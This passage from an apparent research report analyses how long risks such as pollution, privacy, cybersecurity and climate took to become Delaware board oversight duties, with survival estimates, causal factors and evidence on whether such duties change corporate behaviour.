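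The court medians come from the Kaplan-Meier method, with the Year 2000 problem kept in the count throughout. Courts recognized privacy at year 21, which left 80% of the risks unrecognized, and pollution at year 25, which left 60%. Climate, not yet recognized, drops out of the count at year 28, leaving only cybersecurity and the Year 2000 problem. When courts recognized cybersecurity at year 32, the unrecognized share therefore halved to 30%. The median is 32 years because that is when the share first falls below half. If a Delaware judge recognized climate risk in 2027, the median would fall to 29.

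Privacy lowers the estimated share of risks without a surviving claim to 80% at year 25. Climate and cybersecurity drop out at years 28 and 37, still without one, and the Plains ruling lowers the share to 40% at year 49. The median of 49 years therefore depends on that one doubtful ruling, and without it there is no median. It is safer to say that the middle delay of the five is at least 38 years, because only privacy and climate could have a shorter one.

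### Years from binding law

A lawyer might instead measure the time from the first binding law. In the SolarWinds case, the judge thought a successful oversight claim probably still requires a violation of law (Hogan Lovells, *SolarWinds Caremark liability rejected in cybersecurity oversight claim*).

| Endpoint | Pollution | Year 2000 | Privacy | Cybersecurity | Climate disclosure | Median | Range so far |
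|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board named | 9 | −1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 to 20 |
| Common practice | 26 | 0 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 0 to 26 |
| Judicial recognition | 26 | Never | 20 | 20 | 13+ | 20 | 20 to 26 |
| Surviving claim | 50 | Never | 24 | 25+ | 13+ | 50 | 24 to 50 |

The median gap of zero years between binding law and naming the board is weaker evidence of speed than it appears, because the 2001 bank guidelines on cybersecurity and the 2013 British rule on emissions each created the legal duty and gave the board a role in it at the same time. The climate figure also depends on which duty is counted. For the duty to oversee climate risk, rather than disclose it, the gap was 16 years, and using that figure would raise the median from 0 to 9 years. The median time from management concern would stay at 12 years.

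Counting from binding law, climate drops out of the data at year 13, still without judicial recognition. Courts recognized two of the remaining four risks at year 20, which brings the share not yet recognized down to half. The three recognized risks took 20 to 26 years from binding law, a narrower range than the 21 to 32 years they took from management concern. This fits the idea that courts mostly follow statutes, but with only three cases, the narrower range could easily be due to chance.

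### A yearly rate for surviving claims

Only two claims survived, so a yearly rate is more useful than a median. A risk counts as open to suit from the year companies began managing it, or from 1996 if that is later, because *Caremark* set out the modern duty that year. It stays open until a claim survives or the danger passes. Pollution was open for 24 years, the Year 2000 problem for 4, privacy for 25, cybersecurity for 30 and climate for 28, or 111 years in all. Two surviving claims in 111 years is 1.8% a year. At that rate, a risk has about a 17% chance of producing a surviving claim within ten years.

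With only two claims, the estimated rate is very uncertain. The standard 95% interval for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to a rate of 0.2% to 6.5% a year. If the Plains claim does not count, pollution stays open until 2026 and the rate falls to one claim in 117 years, or 0.9% a year.

The failure of past cybersecurity suits may be only weak evidence that later ones will fail. Courts have dismissed six derivative suits over breaches, at Wyndham, Target, Home Depot, Marriott, SolarWinds and the payment processor Heartland. The D&O Diary's *Home Depot Data Breach Derivative Lawsuit Dismissed* (2016) notes the Heartland dismissal. If every such suit had a one-in-four chance of surviving, all six would still fail about 18% of the time.

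### Testing the medians

| Measure | Main estimate | One start date moved by five years | One risk dropped | Year 2000 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board named | 12 years | 8 to 15 | 10 to 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Common practice | 24 years | 22 to 25 | 23 to 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Judicial recognition | 32 years | 27 to 37 | 25 to 32 | 25 |
| Surviving claim | 49 years | 44 to 54 | 49, or no median without pollution | 49 |
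| Surviving claims per year | 1.8% | 1.8% to 1.9% | 1.1% to 2.5% | 1.9% |

In the first four rows, the count starts at management concern. Moving all five start dates five years earlier adds five years to each median, and moving them five years later subtracts five. The yearly rate hardly changes, because pollution and cybersecurity are open from 1996 either way.

Dropping the Year 2000 problem cuts the median time to judicial recognition from 32 years to 25. Dropping cybersecurity or climate instead has the same effect, and removing any other single risk has no larger effect. For a new risk that might fade away, 32 years is the better figure.

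The median depends even more on which ruling counts as recognition than on which cases are included. It would rise from 32 years to 46 if the recognition of pollution were dated from the Duke Energy ruling in 2017 instead of from Allen's passing remark in *Caremark*.

### Did later risks move faster?

Privacy took 25 years to produce a surviving claim and pollution took 49, but *Caremark* did not exist for the first 25 of those 49 years. Counted from the *Caremark* decision in 1996, pollution took 24 years, slightly less than privacy, so the difference between the two is not good evidence of acceleration.

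The earlier milestones do not show later risks moving faster either. Once companies were managing pollution, the oldest of the five risks, regulators took 8 years to name boards. They took 15 years for climate disclosure and 21 for privacy, the two newest. The Year 2000 problem was faster than all of them, but it had a fixed deadline.

*Marchand*, decided in 2019, seems to have raised the odds that a claim survives, for old and new risks alike. The five risks were open to suit for a combined 111 years. No claim survived in the 92 years that came before the ruling, and two survived in the 19 since, or about 10.5% a year. If the true rate had been constant, the chance that both claims would fall in those 19 years is (19/111)², or about 3%.

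Lawyers noticed the change at the time. Bird (2021), in *Caremark Compliance for the Next Twenty-Five Years*, described a "veritable graveyard" of earlier oversight suits and thought that *Marchand* and a case about the drug company Clovis pointed to a stricter duty. After another claim survived dismissal in spring 2020, *Another Caremark Claim Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2020) noted that Delaware courts had routinely dismissed such claims for decades. A few had survived before, including a 2003 federal appeals case over Abbott Laboratories' violations of drug manufacturing rules.

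More suits may explain part of the increase. In its SolarWinds opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that oversight claims had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain", largely since *Marchand*. With more suits filed, more would probably have survived even if judges had become no more receptive.

The later rate is more relevant to a risk that emerges now, because *Caremark* and *Marchand* are both already in place. But that rate is much less certain, since two claims in 19 years are compatible with anything from about 1.3% to 38% a year.

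### Foreign bribery

Foreign bribery and workplace sexual misconduct help show whether the five risks are typical. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after hundreds of companies had told the SEC about questionable payments. By then, SEC settlements had already put outside directors on committees investigating some of the companies. For bribery, management concern, binding law and a role for the board therefore all arrived within about two years.

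Courts took much longer. In January 2010, in *In re Dow Chem*, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit alleging that Dow Chemical officers had bribed Kuwaiti officials over a joint venture and that the directors had, among other wrongs, failed to detect and prevent it. According to Mondaq's *The Best Defense Is a Good Defense*, Dow's strong anti-corruption policy defeated the claim. That defense matters only if the board's duty covers bribery, so 2010 is a reasonable date for when courts recognized the duty, 34 years after 1976, when companies were already managing the problem.

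No oversight claim about foreign bribery is known to have survived in the 50 years since 1976. *Following on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (Jara, 2013) found that shareholders were increasingly suing over weak anti-bribery controls, but that the demand rule kept stopping them. Courts were still routinely dismissing these suits two years later, according to Ropes & Gray's *Courts Continue to Dismiss Shareholder Suits Based on FCPA Violations* (2015).

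Directors could avoid liability even when their company had violated the bribery law. The SEC determined that the chipmaker Qualcomm had done so between 2002 and 2012, but the Delaware Court of Chancery still ruled for its directors in *In re Qualcomm Inc. FCPA S'holder Deriv. Litig* (2017). The audit committee reports that shareholders cited as warnings also described what the board planned to do about them. Walmart's directors avoided a Delaware suit over bribery in Mexico because an Arkansas judge had already dismissed a parallel suit, Compliance Week reported.

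### Workplace sexual misconduct

Large companies were writing harassment policies by the mid-1980s, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that sexual harassment could violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A court recognized harassment as a fiduciary duty issue 37 years later, in a case about McDonald's.

In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Laster refused to dismiss claims against David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources. He held that corporate officers have oversight duties too, and that Fairhurst could have breached the duty of loyalty by harassing employees. But by March 1 Laster had dismissed the whole case, including the claims against Fairhurst. He found that the board had responded to the warnings, so the directors faced no serious threat of liability and could decide impartially whether the company should sue.

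The first claim against directors to survive dismissal came in January 2026. In *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026) considered allegations that two top agents at the real estate company eXp had for years drugged and raped colleagues at company events. Twenty survivors reported the crimes to one director, who raised them at two board meetings. The board rejected its outside lawyers' advice to commission an independent investigation, and that director lost her seat. McCormick thought the response was weak enough to suggest bad faith. McDonald's board, by contrast, had acted within a month and changed policies across the company.

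The plaintiffs' side believed this was the Court of Chancery's first decision to uphold such claims, according to an announcement on Business Wire. The decision came 40 years after 1986. Counting from the #MeToo scandals of 2017 would give nine years, but personnel departments had already been managing the risk for three decades by then.

The law is not settled. In late 2025 Vice Chancellor Will held, in a case about the company Credit Glory, that an officer's harassment of employees was not a breach of fiduciary duty. That case involved no oversight claim, so both rulings could stand, but McCormick wrote more than 20 pages disagreeing with Will's reasoning. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Board Failed to Respond to Sexual Misconduct Red Flags* (2026) expects that the Delaware Supreme Court will have to decide between them. Bloomberg Law's *EXp Shareholders Back DExit Plan After Court Loss* (2026)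 reports that eXp's shareholders voted in May to move the company's incorporation to Texas. If many companies did the same, Delaware judges would have fewer chances to recognize new risks.

Both risks were open to suit for 30 years each, starting in 1996. Adding those 60 years and one surviving claim to the five original risks gives three claims in 171 years, so the rate is still 1.8% a year. The median for judicial recognition rises from 32 years to 34, and the median for a surviving claim stays at 49. All three claims came in the 33 years of exposure after *Marchand*, so the rate for that period becomes about 9% a year.

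### Risks that faded

These risks are all well known, so they probably overstate how often new risks become fiduciary duties. Other risks got boards' attention but never became duties.

Bird flu led many large companies to prepare pandemic plans in 2005 and 2006, and in December 2007 federal bank regulators told boards to oversee their banks' plans. COVID-19 later caused the kind of disruption those plans were for. Yet no known court ruling has let shareholders proceed with a claim against directors for failing to prepare.

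Diversity also got boards' attention and then lost legal support. From July 2020, shareholders sued the directors of Facebook, Oracle, Qualcomm and other companies, partly over the lack of Black directors, and courts dismissed the leading suits. In 2021, the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule requiring listed companies to have diverse directors or explain why they did not. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in December 2024.

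Nobody knows how many risks without a surviving claim are missing from the selection. Adding ten more like pandemic planning, each open to lawsuits for 20 years, would lower the rate from 1.8% to 0.8% a year. The selection also leaves out the claims over food safety at Blue Bell and aircraft safety at Boeing, which survived in 2019 and 2021. Adding those two subjects would raise the rate to five claims in 219 years, or 2.3% a year. But both were old hazards at the center of the companies' business, so they are weaker evidence of how a new risk will fare. The selection probably omits more risks without a surviving claim than risks with one, because lawyers write about every claim that survives.

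### How much five cases can support

If the five risks were random draws from a large pool, each would have an even chance of falling below the pool's median delay. The chance that the median lies between the shortest and longest of the five delays would then be 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 94%. For naming the board, that range is 2 to 21 years. For judicial recognition, the range has no upper limit because courts never recognized the Year 2000 problem, but there would be a 97% chance that the median is at least 21 years. The five were not random draws, so the real uncertainty is wider.

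The order of events is more reliable than the durations because it does not depend on the start dates. Privacy was the only one of the five risks that a court recognized before any regulator or settlement had named the board. Slights ruled about two months before the FTC announced its settlement with Facebook. Both surviving claims, over privacy and pollution, came after most exposed companies had probably assigned the risk to their boards.

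## What sped recognition up, and what held it back?

Regulators who could inspect companies did the most to make boards responsible early. Shareholders who sued depended much more on showing that the company had broken a law, and on the change in judges' approach that came with *Marchand* in 2019. Investors sometimes sped up recognition, while liability insurers mostly reacted to risks already well known.

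| Factor | Cases that fit | Cases that do not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that inspects companies | Year 2000 and cybersecurity at banks | Climate at American banks, where regulators withdrew the duty | Probable cause of early board duties |
| Law the company can break | Privacy, pollution | Climate, which has laws but no surviving claim | Close to necessary for a surviving claim, but not enough |
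| Fixed deadline | Year 2000 at banks | Year 2000 at other companies | Probably made regulators hurry; only one case |
| Visible disaster | Pollution, privacy | Year 2000, cybersecurity | Cause of suits and of changes at particular companies |
| Disclosure rules | Pollution, climate | Year 2000, cybersecurity | Contributing cause |
| Investor pressure | Pollution, climate | Privacy, cybersecurity | Contributing cause at some companies |
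| Liability insurers | None clearly | Pollution, which they mostly refused to cover | Coincided with recognition or followed it |

### Banks and other companies

Banks and other companies faced the same Year 2000 date problem and many of the same hackers, so comparing them is the best available test of what a regulator adds. In December 1997, bank regulators told bank boards to oversee the repairs, while other public companies had only the SEC's guidance on what to tell investors. Monteleone (1999) noted in *Y2K* that many financial institutions needed a program in place by the end of 1998, but that the SEC's releases did not have the force of law.

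For hacking, the gap between banks and other companies was much longer, at least 22 years. Bank boards became responsible in 2001, but no general American rule makes other companies' boards responsible even now. The closest is the SEC's 2023 rule, which only requires companies to describe what their boards do.

Bank regulators' powers most likely led to the duty, and the Year 2000 deadline most likely made the regulators act faster. Every company faced that deadline, but only banks' boards are known to have received instructions like these, so the deadline was not enough by itself. Hacking had no deadline, and bank regulators still acted, though they took 12 years instead of two.

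Regulators had more reason to worry about banks than about other companies, because a computer failure at one bank can spread to others and the government insures deposits. That could also explain the gap, but a failure at a hospital or a power company can do great harm too. Bank regulators had an unusual combination of powers: they already set management standards, sent examiners to read board reports, and could act before anything went wrong.

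Climate is a weaker example. American bank regulators gave boards instructions on climate risk in October 2023, only five months before the SEC adopted its climate rule, and neither is in force today.

Supervision does not seem to have helped shareholders in court, since no oversight claim over either risk is known to have survived. It may have hurt them, because directors can also use the reports and minutes that regulators demanded to defend themselves.

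### A law to break

Both surviving claims, over privacy and pollution, involved alleged or proven lawbreaking. But lawbreaking was not enough to defeat Duke Energy's directors.

Shapira, in *Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance), argues that courts care about whether a risk is critical to the company, not whether a law covers it. The best support is the Boeing case, where the judge wrote that a board may fail in its duty even if the company's product "facially satisfies regulatory requirements". But aircraft safety is heavily regulated, and Shapira acknowledged in 2022 that no claim based purely on a nonlegal risk had yet succeeded in Delaware.

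So a law seems almost necessary for a claim to survive. But the date of the first binding law is a poor guide to when courts will recognize a duty, because recognition came two decades or more later.

### Disasters and disclosure

Disasters affect which boards change first and which directors shareholders sue, but they have much less influence on whether the suits succeed. Exxon agreed to change its board within two months of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Facebook had to accept a privacy committee 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica reports. Neither change would probably have come when it did without the scandal. But shareholders rarely sue until the company has lost money, so some kind of disaster precedes almost every oversight suit, which makes the effect of disasters easy to overestimate. Marriott and SolarWinds suffered enormous hacks, and the shareholders who sued their directors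 still lost. Boards can also become responsible for a risk without a disaster, as bank boards did for Year 2000 repairs before anything serious had failed.

A disclosure rule can influence directors by making them describe their own work. The TCFD's voluntary recommendation that companies describe their board's oversight of climate risk probably had this effect.

The SEC's Year 2000 guidance did not give boards specific duties, and neither did its pollution rules. The Year 2000 guidance required a company to disclose if it had not finished assessing its systems, which in practice covered virtually every public company, according to Monteleone, but the early disclosures were boilerplate. On pollution, U.S. Steel's board got specific duties only because the SEC sued the company and negotiated a settlement. The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule came too late to have caused boards to oversee that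 risk, since most of the largest American companies had assigned it to a board committee years earlier.

### Investors and proxy advisers

Pressure from pension funds changed Exxon's board, but outside shareholders had no such power at Facebook. Most large investors own shares in too many companies to study each one, so they buy voting advice from two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. These firms' written policies show when each risk became a reason to oppose a director.

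ISS already had a policy of opposing directors, in extraordinary circumstances, over failures of risk oversight. The law firm Cooley (2020) lists ISS's examples as bribery, large or repeated fines, serious legal judgments or settlements, and hedging of company stock. A board that neglected pollution or privacy could therefore lose ISS's support, but mainly after a regulator or court had penalized the company. In November 2020, ISS's *Americas Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates for 2021* (2020) added "demonstrably poor risk oversight of environmental and social issues, including climate change" to the examples. For 2022, ISS adopted a separate policy of opposing directors at some of the companies with the highest emissions.

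Glass Lewis added discussions of cyber and climate oversight to its guidelines for 2023. According to *Glass Lewis 2023 Policies Guidelines* (Castro, Keatinge and Vu, 2022), the firm would generally oppose directors over cybersecurity only if an attack had significantly harmed shareholders and the board's oversight or disclosure was inadequate. It was stricter on environmental and social issues as a whole. At the thousand or so largest companies, it would usually oppose the chair of the governance committee if the company did not explicitly disclose the board's role in overseeing those issues.

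| Policy | Published | Years after management concern | Years after common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS on climate | 2020 | 22 | −2 |
| Glass Lewis on climate | 2022 | 24 | 0 |
| Glass Lewis on cybersecurity | 2022 | 33 | 7 |

Glass Lewis cannot have caused boards to take up cybersecurity, because most had done so years earlier. Its climate policies came early enough to have had some effect, especially on companies that had not yet assigned the subject to anyone. Georgeson's *2024 Glass Lewis US Policy Updates* explains that for 2024 Glass Lewis extended its climate policy to more large companies and wanted the board's responsibility written into a committee charter or similar document. But the date when climate oversight became common practice is an estimate, and companies were also responding to British reporting rules and the TCFD at the time.

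Both firms have since retreated. In October 2025 Glass Lewis said it would stop issuing a single set of recommendations from 2027, after Republicans criticized its diversity and environmental criteria, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). For 2026 ISS stopped supporting several common kinds of environmental and social shareholder proposals by default, a change that Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) links partly to political pressure. The ISS change did not cover votes on directors.

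A December 2025 executive order then directed the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether proxy advisers were breaking antitrust law (Skadden, *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory*, 2025). *Executive Order Targeting ISS and Glass Lewis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) suggests the order may speed up the retreat.

### Liability insurers

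Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to pay for suits against their leaders. In principle, an insurer could make a board take a risk seriously by asking about it every year and by charging careless boards more or refusing to cover them. Baker and Griffith, in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that insurers did almost no such monitoring. They partly blamed the managers who buy the insurance, because those managers want protection for themselves and have little interest in being monitored.

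Insurers mostly refused to cover pollution. By 2007 most D&O policies excluded claims connected with it, often in wording broad enough to include a shareholder suit over the company's losses, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Pollution* (2007). A few insurers made limited exceptions for derivative suits. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that one such exclusion barred cover for a derivative suit over a waste company's illegal dumping, according to *Pollution Exclusion Bars Coverage for Securities and Derivative Actions* (2004). An exclusion might make directors more careful, because they could have to pay claims themselves. But it also removes the insurance money that makes a suit worth bringing, which may be one reason so few oversight claims over pollution have reached a judge, though this is a guess.

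The Year 2000 problem got a faster response. In May 1998, the Law Society of Ireland's *Professional indemnity insurance* warned solicitors that insurers were discussing questionnaires and exclusions for their professional cover. Accounts of the American D&O market conflict. Monteleone, claims counsel at the insurer Reliance National, wrote in 1999 that D&O insurers had used Year 2000 exclusions in only a few situations, and expected competition to stop them from spreading. PropertyCasualty360's *Date Recognition* (2004) says that "many" insurers had added them in the late 1990s, while others relied on questionnaires. Monteleone wrote closer to the events, but exclusions could have spread after the article appeared. Either way, bank regulators had named boards by 1997, so insurers probably did not cause the faster response.

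More recently, some insurers have begun asking companies about their boards. For *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors*, Miazad (2024) interviewed underwriters and brokers in 2022 and early 2023. One underwriter said client meetings now included a solid block of time on ESG oversight. The same underwriter, citing the rise in oversight suits, asked whether a client's board had a privacy or safety expert or a special committee for its mission-critical risk. In 2021, the insurance broker Marsh started a program in which companies with a favorable review from a law firm could seek better terms, typically a discount.

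These questions came two or three years after *Marchand*, so the courts seem to have influenced insurers more than insurers influenced the courts. The interviews are also weak evidence of how much changed, because underwriters were describing their own work and gave few details about how good oversight affected prices. Hourigan's *The Audit Committee*, published on The D&O Diary, argues that underwriting still lags behind Delaware law.

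### *Marchand* as a shared cause

*Marchand* helped shareholders with oversight claims about any kind of risk. Shapira reports that within little more than a year, three more such claims survived, over cancer drug trials, a car parts maker's financial reports and the handling of drugs. None concerned the five risks, which suggests that judges had changed their approach to oversight claims in general.

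The dates after 2019 are therefore not independent. The pollution and privacy claims survived only three years apart, so their measured delays differ mainly because companies began managing pollution much earlier. In a sense both delays measure the wait for *Marchand*, which no longer applies to a risk that emerges today. The two claims also provide less evidence about the yearly rate than two unrelated ones would, so the standard interval understates the uncertainty. Another general ruling could raise or lower the odds for every risk.

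On May 30, 2019, Slights found some evidence of poor privacy oversight at Facebook. That date does not belong in this group because it came 20 days before the *Marchand* ruling.

Some of the progress credited to *Marchand* may also have come from better evidence. In the same years, judges were giving shareholders more of companies' internal records before they sued. Boeing's shareholders, for example, had more than 630,000 pages. There are too few cases to separate the effect of this evidence from that of a test friendlier to shareholders.

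### Outsiders, the public and politics

Judges are slower to blame directors for damage done by outsiders because, as Shapira notes, they see a hacked company as a victim. The claim over Facebook users' data survived even though outsiders took the data, but Facebook was under a legal order to control what outsiders could get. An outsider's involvement therefore seems to protect directors most when the company isn't legally required to guard against outsiders.

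Harm to the public does not help a shareholder's case against a board unless the company loses money too. CERCLA and the FTC's penalty against Facebook made companies pay for such harm, but most companies bear very little of the cost of their greenhouse gas emissions. Shapira thinks that climate risk may be critical for only a limited number of companies, and that shareholders would have trouble linking a board's inaction to the harm. The small cost to companies has probably delayed recognition of climate risk as a board duty, though weak American disclosure law also makes climate claims harder to bring.

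Political reversal clearly held back climate disclosure in the United States. It did not undo the duties for pollution or privacy, perhaps because many of those duties came from statutes, which agencies cannot repeal.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which narrowed shareholders' access to company records and gave more protection to deals in which a controlling shareholder or a director has a conflict of interest. *Changes in Delaware Corporate Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes the bill as largely an attempt to stop companies from moving their incorporation to states such as Nevada and Texas. *New Day, New Rules* (Skadden, 2026) defends the records changes, saying requests had become months-long disputes over emails and texts, much like evidence-gathering in a full lawsuit.

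Section 220 now lists the records a shareholder can normally inspect, including board minutes and the materials directors received for their meetings. Some categories go back only three years. The changes apply to requests made after February 17, 2025, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). A shareholder who wants anything else must generally show a compelling need for it. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) notes that this exception might apply so often that the limits have little effect.

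The amendments should do less damage to claims like the one in *Marchand*, which relied on how little the board's minutes contained. They are a bigger problem for a shareholder trying to prove that directors knew about a violation and ignored it, since the evidence is often in emails. Slights ordered Facebook to hand over emails as well as formal board papers, and such an order would be harder to get today. A judge can now also read in full any document that a shareholder quotes. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) expects this to be particularly useful to companies defending oversight suits.

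The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 on February 27, 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*). One question was whether the law took away too much of the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to grant remedies. Bloomberg Law's *Turbulent Era in Delaware Ends With Chancery Ailing* (2026) suggests that the ruling blurred the line between legislators and judges.

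There is much less law on how the new limits work. A magistrate (a junior judge) applied them on December 8, 2025, but the shareholder in that case wanted to value a company, not investigate its board, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026). Two weeks later another magistrate granted an inspection in *Moran v. Unation*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* says the opinion confirms heavier burdens on shareholders. But A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* notes that the company had not appeared in court, so nobody argued its side. In spring 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court split 3–2 in a records case. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (2026) describes the decision as a sign of flexibility, but the case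 may have involved the older version of the statute.

Oversight claims have survived since SB 21 passed, including one in January 2026 over sexual misconduct at eXp, but the shareholders who brought them had probably gathered their evidence under the old rules. If new suits take about five years from the first request for records to a ruling, as Facebook's did, it may not be clear until about 2030 how SB 21 affects whether claims survive.

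## Does a recognized duty change what companies do?

The oversight duty has changed what boards discuss and record, but it is much less certain that the duty prevents harm. In the most relevant study, workplace injuries fell by about 8% after a Delaware ruling on the duties of corporate officers. Studies of state laws that made derivative suits harder to bring contradict each other, and one found that the laws had no meaningful effect on such suits.

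### Boeing's two cases

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the oversight claim proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety from the plane's development until its grounding in 2019. A former director had said that the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

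The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, and to send regular safety reports to a board committee. The suit was not the only reason for these changes. Boeing's board had set up its safety committee in August 2019, two years before the ruling, and in 2021 the company also made compliance commitments to the Justice Department and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

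The board then paid much more attention to safety, discussing it at every meeting. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. But on January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) flew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had taken out four bolts to open the plug and repair some rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work.

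Boeing shareholders sued again, arguing that a new failure after reforms should lead to stiffer liability (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit*, 2026). On August 13, 2026, Zurn applied the usual test and dismissed the suit (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

### What the 2026 opinion requires

Directors still have to make a good-faith effort to oversee major risks, but they do not have to succeed in preventing harm. If shareholders claim that the board ignored a warning, they have to show three things about it:

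- It pointed to lawbreaking or serious harm ahead. Boeing's directors knew that many workers were new after the pandemic and that suppliers were sending defective parts, but Zurn classed these as business risks.
- The directors actually saw it.
- It concerned a problem similar to the one that caused the harm. Reports about stray objects left inside aircraft did not count, because the shareholders had not linked them to the missing bolts.

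Even repeated reports of rule-breaking may not require a board to step in if managers are working on the problem. Boeing's workers sometimes stamped a manufacturing step as complete when they should not have. For two years, managers told the board's committees about this and about their plans for more training and simpler instructions. In 2023 they reported that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet made a meaningful difference. Zurn saw this as a risk that managers were dealing with, so the board did not have to intervene.

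Because shareholders must show that directors saw a warning, directors can benefit when it never reaches them. According to a plea agreement between Boeing and the Justice Department, which a federal judge later rejected, the FAA had acted against Boeing many times since 2019 over its policy on removing parts. The door plug workers failed to document such a removal. The warning closest to the cause of the accident may never have reached the board. Reports to the audit committee mentioned letters and notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about, which helped the directors win.

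Zurn had a good reason for being strict. The plaintiffs recited routine board reports for 95 pages of their complaint and treated nearly all of them as red flags. If courts accepted that approach, directors could lower their risk of liability by receiving fewer reports, which was the weakness of the law after *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*. But a board that wants only to protect itself can now collect reports, note that managers have a plan, and do nothing more. Zurn's opinion doesn't protect directors who see a clear violation and do nothing, as eXp's directors allegedly did.

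### Injuries after a Delaware ruling

In January 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* that corporate officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. The case was about the failed sale of a bank and had nothing to do with safety. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) uses the ruling to test whether giving managers a legal duty makes workplaces safer.

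The study compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces, in the same industries, whose owners were incorporated elsewhere. It used federal injury records from 2006 to 2011 and a method called difference-in-differences, which measured how much more the injury rate changed in the Delaware group than in the other. The annual injury rate per 100 full-time workers fell by 0.64 more in the Delaware group, or about 8% of the average rate of 8.1. The rate of severe injuries fell by 0.62 more, or 10.5% of the average severe injury rate.

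Some details suggest that the ruling caused the drop. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The effect was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, which makes sense because executives who were directors already had these duties. It was also larger at companies that already had a risk management program, so the duty may have made managers use their existing systems.

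The study's main weakness is that the law changed once, in one state, during a financial crisis. Anything else that affected Delaware companies in 2009 could have produced the same result, although Shen and colleagues found no sign that the crisis hit those companies differently. The usual margins of error also tend to be too narrow when only one state changes its law. Finally, the managers in the study run operations every day, while outside directors meet a few times a year, so a duty on directors might well have a smaller effect.

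Boards can affect safety, though. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) examines companies that had to adopt independent boards after a rule change. Compared with other companies, their rate of injuries and illnesses fell by 9% of the average, and their chance of violating federal safety standards fell by 17%. The study tested the effect of board independence, not the effect of directors' legal duties.

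### Laws that made suits harder

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit, even if asking would be futile. Delaware never adopted one. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare companies in states that had just changed their law with companies in states that had not. The laws made derivative suits harder to bring, so if the threat of these suits makes companies careful, companies in the states that adopted them should have become less careful.

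The findings on workplace safety fit that prediction. Wang (2021), in *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health*, found that workplaces became less safe after the laws passed, especially at companies with weak governance and in industries with few union members.

The findings on greenhouse gases conflict. Ahmed and Mertzanis (2025), in *Litigation pressure and pollution*, studied S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2020 and estimated that emissions were 48% higher after the laws. Treepongkaruna, Boonlert-U-Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder litigation and carbon emissions*, studied 2002 to 2016 and found that emissions fell. The 19% decline they report is 19% of a standard deviation, and their estimate implies that emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 32%. They suggest that managers who are safe from lawsuits feel freer to invest in long-term environmental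 projects.

Neither result is convincing. Only four of the 23 states adopted their laws after 2002, so the second study's estimate depends on the few companies incorporated in those states. The first study covers more of the legal changes, but few companies published emissions figures in the 1990s. Both estimated effects are also implausibly large. Shareholders have hardly ever sued directors over emissions, so it is hard to see why a procedural rule about such suits would change emissions by a third or a half.

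A more basic problem with all of these studies is that universal demand laws may not have reduced the threat of derivative suits. *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that the laws had no meaningful effect on derivative litigation from 1996 to 2015. It also found no effect on executive pay, corporate governance, voluntary disclosure or aggressive accounting. If the laws did not reduce the threat of suits, something else must explain the changes in injuries and emissions. Directors might have felt safer even though shareholders sued as often as before, but then the study would probably have found some change in how they ran their companies.

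Results on risk-taking are also mixed. Treepongkaruna and colleagues list studies that found more spending on research and better mergers after the laws, and others that found worse company performance and more insider trading. Researchers have now tested the same 23 laws against so many outcomes that some findings are probably due to chance.

### Do board committees prevent incidents?

No known study has tested as carefully whether board committees on cybersecurity or the environment reduce later incidents. A simple comparison of companies with and without a committee would be misleading, because companies choose whether to form one.

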